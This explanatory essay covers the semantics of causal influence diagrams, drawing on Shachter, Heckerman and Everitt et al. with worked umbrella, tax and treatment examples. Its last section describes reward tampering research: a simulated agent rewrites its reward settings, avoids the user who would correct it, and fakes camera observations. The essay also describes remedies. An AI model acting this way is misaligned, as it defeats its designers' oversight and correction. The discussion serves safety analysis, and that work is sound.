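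In the reversed diagram, the arc runs from the forecast to the weather, and the weather's table contains P(rain | dry forecast) = 0.087. Someone who reads this arc as causal will keep that table when the forecast is fixed. The probability of rain then seems to drop from 0.3 to 0.087, and

EU = max(79.1, 91.3) = 91.3.

On this reading, bribing the forecaster prevents rain. The figure is higher than 91, the most utility the agent could achieve with a clairvoyant's information about the weather, so the excess can only come from an imaginary change in the weather itself.

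Before this option was added, the two diagrams gave the same result for every policy. They now differ because they factor the same joint distribution differently, and an intervention removes one factor and keeps the other.

It does not follow that the weather causes the forecast, since both presumably depend on an earlier state of the atmosphere. The distinction matters for other interventions. Suppose that after the forecast somebody seeds the clouds far out at sea, so that no rain reaches the agent, who is unaware of this and follows the usual policy. The forecast is still wet on 31% of days, and on those days the agent carries an umbrella unnecessarily, so expected utility is 0.31 × 80 + 0.69 × 100 = 93.8. If the arc from weather to forecast were causal, preventing rain would also reduce wet forecasts to 10% of days, and expected utility would be 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 100 = 98.

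| Diagram, with every arc read as causal | Best existing policy | Forecast fixed at "dry", agent told | Rain prevented, agent not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather → forecast | 85.4 | 77 | 98 |
| Forecast → weather | 85.4 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Forecast ← atmosphere → weather | 85.4 | 77 | 93.8 |

Only the diagram with the atmosphere is correct for both interventions, so a diagram can be causal enough for one new option but not for another. Similarly, in an abstract example from Everitt and colleagues, reversing an arc changes which variable the agent would benefit from controlling.

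### The values of do, control and revelation

Shachter and Heckerman distinguish three measures of what a change in a variable would be worth:

- The value of do is the most a decision maker should pay for an atomic intervention that sets the variable to its best value.
- The value of control is the most they should pay a hypothetical wizard to choose how the variable depends on its parents. The wizard sets the mapping variable, and so can pick a different value for each state of the parents.
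- The value of revelation is how much better off they would be on learning that the variable had taken its best value without any intervention. Ronald Howard suggested this passive measure because atomic interventions are often implausible.

In one example, a firm sees a forecast of demand and then decides how much stock to hold. Setting the forecast to "highest demand" would not raise profits, because the firm could no longer learn anything about real demand from it. The firm would instead like to control the quality of the forecast. If the forecast has as many possible values as demand does, the wizard can make the two match exactly, which is as good as clairvoyance.

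The same holds in the umbrella problem, where the forecast and the weather each have two values. The expected utility is 85.4 before any change, and the table shows it after each kind of change.

| Variable | Do | Control | Revelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 77 | 91 | 91.3 |
| Weather | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The wizard can choose among four functions from the weather to the forecast. Two of them ignore the weather and give 77. A forecast that is always right gives 91, and so does one that is always wrong, provided the agent knows it is wrong and does the opposite. Control over the forecast is therefore worth 91 − 85.4 = 5.6.

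The figure for revelation, 91.3, is the expected utility of an agent who has just heard an honest dry forecast. The reversed diagram gave the same figure for fixing the forecast, because reading the reversed arc as causal treats a forced announcement as if it were honest.

Shachter and Heckerman put the value of do for a forecast at zero, although fixing the umbrella forecast lowers expected utility by 8.4. The two figures are compatible because the value of do is what someone would pay for the intervention, and nobody would pay for this one. An agent who has the option to intervene can leave the forecaster alone and keep an expected utility of 85.4, but loses 8.4 if somebody else fixes the forecast.

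For the weather, all three measures agree. Shachter and Heckerman prove that this happens in a causal model of Pearl's kind whenever a variable has no parents, or d-separates its parents from the value nodes. Having no parents leaves the wizard nothing to respond to, and leaves the news nothing further back to be evidence about. When there are parents, the argument has two steps:

1. Learning that x has its best value x\* changes one's beliefs about the parents of x, whereas setting x to x\* does not. But if the parents matter to utility only through x, those beliefs make no difference once x is known. So P(value | do(x\*)) = P(value | x\*), and do and revelation are worth the same.
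2. The wizard could fit x to the state of its parents. But if they matter only through x, then x\* is best in every state, so control is worth no more than do.

In the infectious disease example, exposure affects infection, which affects health. Infection has a parent, but the three values are still equal because exposure harms health only through infection. The forecast fails the test because its parent, the weather, affects utility directly.

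Everitt and colleagues (2019) point out that control is never worth less than do, because the wizard can always choose a constant. Revelation can be worth more than either. For example, learning that the forecast is good makes good weather more likely, but a wizard who controls the forecast cannot change the weather.

In an example from the same paper, the direction of an arc determines whether a variable appears worth controlling. An app recommends how many calories a user should eat, and its utility is the user's fitness. It observes a step count, which is an imperfect sign of how active the user is. Exercise also makes gym clothes dirty. Observing the clothes would help the app, since people may not wear the tracker at the gym, but dirtying them by other means would make nobody fitter. In the graph, an open trail connects the clothes to fitness, which is enough for an observation to have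 value. Control can have value only if a directed path leads from the variable to a value node after the nonrequisite information arcs are removed. Reversing the arc from activity to dirty clothes would create such a path, and the app would then appear to benefit from dirtying the clothes.

The directed path may run through the decision. The forecast's only path to utility runs through the umbrella decision, so controlling the forecast can help only by improving what the agent knows. The weather also has an arc directly to utility, so controlling it helps directly.

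Perfect control can also be a misleading benchmark. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, by David and James Matheson (2005), warns that a perfect intervention may be worth a lot even if a slightly imperfect one is worth little, and rates the quality of interventions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the umbrella agent has no forecast and can buy one that is equally likely to be right in any weather. A perfect forecast raises expected utility from 77 to 91. One that is right 80% of the time raises it to 84, and one that is right 60% of the time is worthless, because the agent does as well by always taking the umbrella.

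### Paying no tax

Shachter and Heckerman's clearest example of the distinction between doing and learning is income tax. Being able to choose to pay no tax is very different from learning that one will pay none, because people who owe no tax have often lost their jobs.

Some invented figures show the size of the difference. A person has a 0.9 probability of keeping their job, in which case they earn 50,000 and pay 10,000 in tax. Otherwise their income is 10,000 and they pay no tax.

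| Situation | Expected income after tax |
|---|---|
| No change | 37,000 |
| The person chooses to pay no tax | 46,000 |
| The person learns that they will pay no tax | 10,000 |
| The person learns that they will pay 10,000 | 40,000 |

The value of do is 9,000. The most valuable outcome to learn is that there will be a tax bill, so the value of revelation is 3,000. This outcome is the opposite of the one that gives the value of do.

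Let x be the tax, y the income before tax and v the income after tax. Then

P(v | do(x)) = Σ P(v | x, y) P(y), and

P(v | x) = Σ P(v | x, y) P(y | x),

where both sums run over the possible incomes. The two lines differ only in their weights. The first uses the ordinary probability of each income, and the second revises it in light of the tax. A person who already knew their income would have no use for either set of weights, and for them doing and learning would come to the same thing.

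The first line is valid because income meets what Shachter and Heckerman call the back door condition. Intervening on the tax does not affect income, and given both the tax and the income, the outcome does not depend on whether somebody intervened. When such a variable is available, data on the tax people happened to pay can replace an experiment.

The value of control comes from choosing a tax for each level of income, as a government does when it sets rates. With the figures above, zero is the best tax at either income, so the value of control is 9,000, the same as the value of do. The two would differ only if the best tax depended on income. Shachter and Heckerman, however, describe all three values as different in this example.

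### What a missing arc out of a decision asserts

In Heckerman and Shachter's causal influence diagrams, a missing arc between a decision and another variable means that the decision can affect that variable only through the paths that are drawn. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story about a monkey's paw that grants wishes. A man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son. He had in mind a diagram in which the wish affects his wealth and nothing else that matters to his happiness. The true diagram also has an arc from the wish to his family's safety.

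He may have been right about the value of money. In their terms, his wish was not a direct intervention on wealth, so he could learn nothing about the value of making the wish from the value of setting his wealth.

A more ordinary example is a software upgrade that fixes bugs. If the upgrade affects system quality only by fixing bugs, the diagram is a chain from the upgrade to the bugs fixed to quality. If the upgrade also introduces new bugs, it has another path to quality, and the bugs fixed are no longer a cause of quality with respect to the upgrade.

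Suppose that a reliable system has a utility of 100 and that the time lost to the upgrade lowers utility by 20. The system is reliable with probability 0.5 as it stands and 0.9 with the old bugs fixed. The chain gives the upgrade an expected utility of 90 − 20 = 70, compared with 50 for leaving the system alone. If half of all upgrades introduce new bugs that lower the probability to 0.3, the true expected utility is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 − 20 = 40, and the upgrade is a mistake.

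One way to correct the diagram is to add the new bugs. Another is to leave out bugs altogether and draw a single arc from the upgrade to quality, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 taken from past upgrades. This crude diagram leads to the right decision about upgrading, but it cannot show the value of a cleaner patch that fixes the old bugs for the same cost without adding new ones. Calculating that value, which is 70 − 50 = 20, requires the path through the bugs.

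Designers can sometimes remove a causal effect so that the diagram is right to omit its arc. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper discusses a system that answers questions and gets a reward for being correct. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true, so there is an arc from the answer to the state of the world. Stuart Armstrong's proposed remedy is to toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system gets a reward if it is correct. As long as the answer stays unread on tails, there is no arc from the answer to the world when the reward depends on the answer.

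### Options and hypothetical interventions

An arc out of a decision concerns an option that someone has, while a causal arc between two chance variables concerns what would happen if someone set the parent variable, even if no one can set it.

Carey and colleagues give an example with both kinds of arc. A lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. This decision affects attendance, and so does illness among the students. The arc from the online lecture to attendance represents the effect of the lecturer's own choice. The arc from illness to attendance, if it is causal, represents the effect of controlling illness, which would help the lecturer but is beyond their power. The lecturer would make the same decision if this arc were reversed and the others adjusted to preserve the probabilities.

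The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* says that a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and also entails counterfactual claims. The lecturer needs only a small part of this, and Heckerman and Shachter's weaker condition covers it. To find the value of controlling illness, Heckerman and Shachter would first add a decision to change it, then require the diagram to be causal with respect to that decision as well. Everitt and colleagues don't need this step because they make every arc causal from the start. They acknowledge that adding a decision for every variable would turn the weaker kind of diagram into their own.

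So the two approaches differ mainly in when the modeller has to commit to causal claims. Heckerman and Shachter's way is better for a person with a fixed list of options, who doesn't need the additional claims and may find them hard to defend. It also makes the person say how the intervention would happen, which the man with the monkey's paw failed to do. But a designer who wants to know what an artificial agent would gain by controlling a variable is worried about interventions that nobody has listed, and a diagram that is causal only for the listed options cannot reveal them.

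### Evidence for each kind of arc

The direct way to test an arc out of a decision is to randomise the choice. If the umbrella agent tossed a coin each morning, it would rain on 30% of days whether or not the agent took the umbrella. Under the best policy, it rained on 77% of the days with the umbrella and 9% of the days without it. The coin toss removes the forecast's influence on the choice, and the equal rates of rain that result support leaving out an arc from the umbrella to the weather.

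Randomising a choice shows how probabilities differ between the options, which is all that a person choosing among them needs to know. It can miss an effect that averages out, as in the bet on a fair coin.

Testing a causal arc between chance variables requires randomising the parent. If a forecaster announced "wet" or "dry" at random, it would rain equally often after both announcements, which would refute the causal reading of the arc from forecast to weather. Testing the arc from weather to forecast would require control over the rain.

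Often people can randomise only something that influences the treatment, not the treatment itself. In the earlier medical example, 60% of patients recover if the doctor recommends the treatment and 35% if the doctor advises against it. Randomising the recommendation would reveal this difference of 25 percentage points, which is all the doctor needs to choose what to recommend. It would also show that the recommendation raises the share of patients who take the treatment from 50% to 100%. Dividing the 0.25 increase in recovery by the 0.5 increase in treatment gives 0.5, the effect of the treatment on recovery among patients who follow the advice.

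The division is valid only if no patient does the opposite of what the doctor says and the recommendation affects recovery solely through the treatment. Heckerman and Shachter note that Angrist and colleagues call the second condition the exclusion restriction, which appears in the graph as a missing arc out of the decision. If the doctor's encouragement cured another 5% of patients by itself, the same division would give 0.6, which would wrongly include the effect of the encouragement in the effect of the treatment. The experiment also does not show how well the treatment works for patients who take it whatever the doctor recommends.

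Even when nobody can carry out an intervention, one can still find out what a person believes it would do. *Causality* (2018) builds a theory of causal graphs on choices between bets, some made after observing a variable and others after somebody sets it. Consider a bet that pays 100 if it rains. To the umbrella agent, it is worth 8.7 after an honest dry forecast and 30 after a dry forecast that the forecaster was bribed to give. A person who would pay 8.7 in both cases is treating the forecast as a cause of the weather. The bets reveal which causal arcs a person believes in, but those beliefs may be false.

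Passive data are weaker evidence for causal arcs than for probabilistic ones, and Heckerman argues that methods for learning networks from data need additional assumptions when the arcs are causal. A longer record of forecasts and weather could not show which way the arc between them runs, as with the two graphs of the gene story. To find the direction, someone has to interfere with a forecast or know how forecasters work.

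## What arcs into value nodes stand for

Decision analysts read all arcs into a value node as showing which variables the agent's utility depends on. Utility is a fixed function of those variables, which are the node's parents. Bielza and colleagues call the arcs functional arcs, and Shachter says they indicate the criteria for making the choice. Because the function represents what the agent wants, an experiment cannot test whether a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 100 to the agent, although it can test whether carrying an umbrella affects the weather.

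On this reading, the parents' values completely determine utility. Value nodes also have no children, as Nielsen and Jensen assume. Anything that seemed to depend on the agent's utility would actually depend on the rain or the umbrella.

### Whether utility can have causes

Heckerman and Shachter allow utility to have causes, because it responds to decisions. In their diagram of harmful smoking, the decision to smoke affects both pleasure and lung cancer, and each has an arc to utility. No choice can change utility without changing pleasure or cancer, so the two together are a cause of utility. The decision to smoke is also a cause by itself.

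By definition, decisions can affect a value node only by changing its parents, whereas the same claim about a chance node may be false.

Some value arcs are not causal in Heckerman and Shachter's sense. In the umbrella problem, the weather has an arc to utility, but it is not a cause of utility with respect to the umbrella decision, because that decision cannot change the weather. Every value arc helps define a preference, and it also represents an effect of the decision if the decision can change the parent.

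Both readings give the same expected utilities, and so the same choices. They differ on whether anyone could intervene on the value node. If the node represents a firm's reported profit, an accountant could falsify it without changing sales or costs. If it represents a feeling of satisfaction, a drug could produce the feeling. But if it represents utility in the decision analysts' sense, raising it without changing an outcome would require changing the person's preferences, and the diagram would then describe a different decision problem.

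### Arcs straight from a decision to value

Shachter describes an investor whose choice of shares affects her profit, which affects her satisfaction. If she would give up some profit to own companies she prefers for other reasons, the diagram also needs a direct arc from her choice of shares to her satisfaction.

An arc from a decision to a value node can mean that the act has a cost or pleasure of its own, or that the diagram leaves out an outcome. If Heckerman and Shachter's smoking diagram had no node for pleasure, it would need an arc from the decision to utility to represent it. In Shachter and Heckerman's example of a firm that offers incentives to boost sales, the incentives affect profit both through sales and directly. The direct arc presumably represents what the incentives cost.

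A modeller can tell the two meanings apart by imagining two options that lead to the same result for every outcome in the diagram and asking why the person would still prefer one. If the reason is another effect, such as nausea, the modeller can add a node for it. If an investor simply does not want to own a tobacco company, there may be nothing to add. The distinction is partly a matter of choice, because Heckerman and Shachter's broad notion of a consequence could include owning tobacco shares.

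### Leaving out an outcome

Suppose a patient recovers with probability 0.7 if treated and 0.4 if not. Recovery is worth 100 and the treatment costs 10. The diagram has an arc from treatment to recovery, and value arcs from both. The expected utilities are

EU(treat) = 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, and

EU(do not treat) = 0.4 × 100 = 40.

Shachter's algorithm can remove the recovery node by averaging over it. This leaves one arc, from treatment to value, with utilities of 60 and 40. The patient should still choose treatment, but the arc that used to represent only the cost of 10 now also represents the effect of treatment on recovery.

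The 60 therefore reflects the chance of recovery as well as the patient's preferences. If a new trial showed that only 45% of treated patients recover, the 60 would fall to 35, and the patient should refuse treatment. So the decision analysts' reading holds strictly only when every uncertain outcome the person cares about has its own node. Bielza and colleagues allow for both cases by describing value nodes as representing "(expected) utilities".

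Like the single-arc diagram of the software upgrade, the smaller diagram cannot show what control over recovery would be worth. Guaranteed recovery without treatment would have a utility of 100, which is 40 more than the patient can expect now.

The smaller diagram is also hard to adapt to another patient. Someone who found the treatment four times as unpleasant would get a utility of 70 − 40 = 30 from it and should refuse. If the diagram includes the recovery node, a doctor can supply the probabilities and each patient the utilities. The smaller diagram requires them to combine both into a single number, such as the 60, which neither could supply alone.

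Even the cost may stand for an uncertain outcome. Shachter's oil wildcatter does not know what drilling will cost. To calculate the value of finding out, Shachter adds a node for what drilling would cost if she drilled, which her decision does not affect. Similarly, the treatment's cost of 10 might be an average. Perhaps 80% of patients have no side effects and 20% have side effects that lower their utility by 50, with the same chance of recovery in both groups. A test that identified the second group in advance would let them refuse treatment. Expected utility would rise from 60 to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64, so the test would be worth up to 4.

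### What a missing value arc asserts

If a variable has no arc to the value node, changing it does not change utility as long as the value node's parents stay the same. The forecast has no arc to the value node because the agent does not care about forecasts for their own sake, although hearing one is worth 8.4. A missing arc from treatment to value would mean that the treatment does not itself lower the patient's utility, and the expected utility of treatment would be 70.

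Data that reveal a dependence can show that a diagram wrongly omits a relevance arc, but omitting a value arc can be a mistake only about what the person wants. Suppose the investor says that she cares only about profit, then pays extra to avoid a tobacco company that would earn her as much as the alternative. Her choice suggests that the diagram lacks a value arc.

If no directed path leads from a decision to any value node, the choice makes no difference to anything the person cares about. Shachter asks why anyone would pay attention to such a decision.

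Modellers occasionally use a value arc to enforce a rule, rather than to represent a preference or an effect. Bielza and colleagues describe an electricity company that can test the components of an advanced reactor before deciding whether to build it. If the test result is bad, the regulator will not license the reactor. One version of the diagram enforces this rule with an arc from the test result to the reactor's profit, and assigns a huge loss to building the reactor after a bad result. The result itself does not affect the profit, and the company does not care about it for its own sake. With the figures in this example, the rule makes no difference, because after a bad result the advanced reactor would lose 7.2 billion dollars on average, while a conventional one would earn 7.76 billion.

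### Several value nodes

Influence diagrams originally had exactly one value node, according to *Variable elimination for influence diagrams with super value nodes* (Luque and Díez, 2010). *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) introduced "super value nodes", which combine the utilities of other value nodes. The graph can then show how utility divides into parts, and an algorithm can work on the parts separately. In these diagrams a value node can have a child, but only if that child helps to calculate the total utility.

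The usual method, adding the utilities, assumes that the value of one outcome does not depend on the others. Suppose the treatment's cost of 10 consists entirely of side effects, and that recovery and side effects have separate value nodes. Consider two gambles, each with two equally likely results:

- Recovery with side effects, or illness without them: (90 + 0) / 2 = 45.
- Recovery without side effects, or illness with them: (100 − 10) / 2 = 45.

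Adding the two utilities makes the gambles equally good. But some patients could tolerate side effects while recovering and would find them unbearable while still ill. They would prefer the first gamble, a preference that a single value node with arcs from both outcomes could represent but no sum of separate utilities could. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general formulas that include addition as a special case. Multiplication, which Nielsen and Jensen also mention, suits cases where one factor scales another, such as years of life and the quality of those years.

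The numbers also involve an assumption about risk. If they are utilities, they already include the person's attitude to risk. If they are sums of money, averaging them treats a certain 50 as equal to an even chance of 0 or 100. Shachter and Heckerman allow for aversion to risk by applying an exponential function to the total, for example

u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/r),

where v is the total and a smaller r means greater caution. With this function, adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which option is best. The most someone should pay for a change is therefore the difference between what the problem is worth to them with and without it.

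If the figures in the treatment case are sums of money, one can calculate the certain amount that would be as good as each option:

| Attitude to risk | Treat | Do not treat | Value of guaranteed recovery without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Cautious (r = 50) | 36.5 | 21.2 | 63.5 |
| Very cautious (r = 10) | 2.0 | 5.1 | 94.9 |

The very cautious patient refuses treatment, because the worst possible result is to pay for it and stay ill. All three patients have the same diagram and probabilities.

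### When value is a physical signal

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to increase a number called the reward, which is usually the output of a computer program. The reward is an event in the world, so the arcs into it are causal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study when a system could gain by interfering with the process that produces its reward.

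A reward can have children, unlike a value node in decision analysis. When the system lacks information about how its reward depends on the state of the world, Everitt and colleagues draw information arcs from earlier rewards to later actions, because each reward is evidence about what earns more reward.

They distinguish two rewards at each time t:

observed reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ\*).

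Here Sₜ is the state of the world, Θₜ is the reward program's current settings, and Θ\* is the settings its designers want. The system receives only the observed reward. Its actions may change Θₜ but not Θ\*.

In the main example, a simulated agent can push diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want each diamond there to earn 1 and each rock to lose 1, but the program initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on two special tiles, one that reverses the sign of the program's reward for diamonds and one that does the same for rocks. The agent maximises observed reward by making both signs positive and pushing everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the observed reward is then 3 and the intended reward is −1.

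The diagram has two paths from the agent's action to the observed reward, one through the state and one through the program's settings. A diagram that represented the reward as a plain statement of preference would omit the second path, so it would not show the agent's reason to tamper with those settings.

One remedy is to have the agent evaluate future states using its present settings, which its next action comes too late to change. This removes the direct benefit of changing the settings, but the agent may still have an incentive to protect them, because its later actions will depend on them. In the example, an agent that takes this dependence into account avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions has no incentive to avoid the user, and gathers diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the settings affect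 the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state.

Another remedy is to make the reward depend on Θ\* itself and treat information from the user as evidence about it. This comes closest to the decision analysts' value node, since the agent cannot change what it is trying to satisfy. But the agent never observes Θ\* or the intended reward, so it cannot learn from experience how the user's information relates to them. The designers must specify that relationship, and if they get it wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

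The agent may also feed false observations to a reward program that it has not altered. In a second version of the example, the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the agent's field of view, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. An arc straight from the real diamonds to the reward would leave out the observation, which is what the agent tampers with. Everitt and colleagues discuss basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping a picture to the lens need not believe that the diamond is real. This approach works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly, and the designers still have to decide which states to reward.
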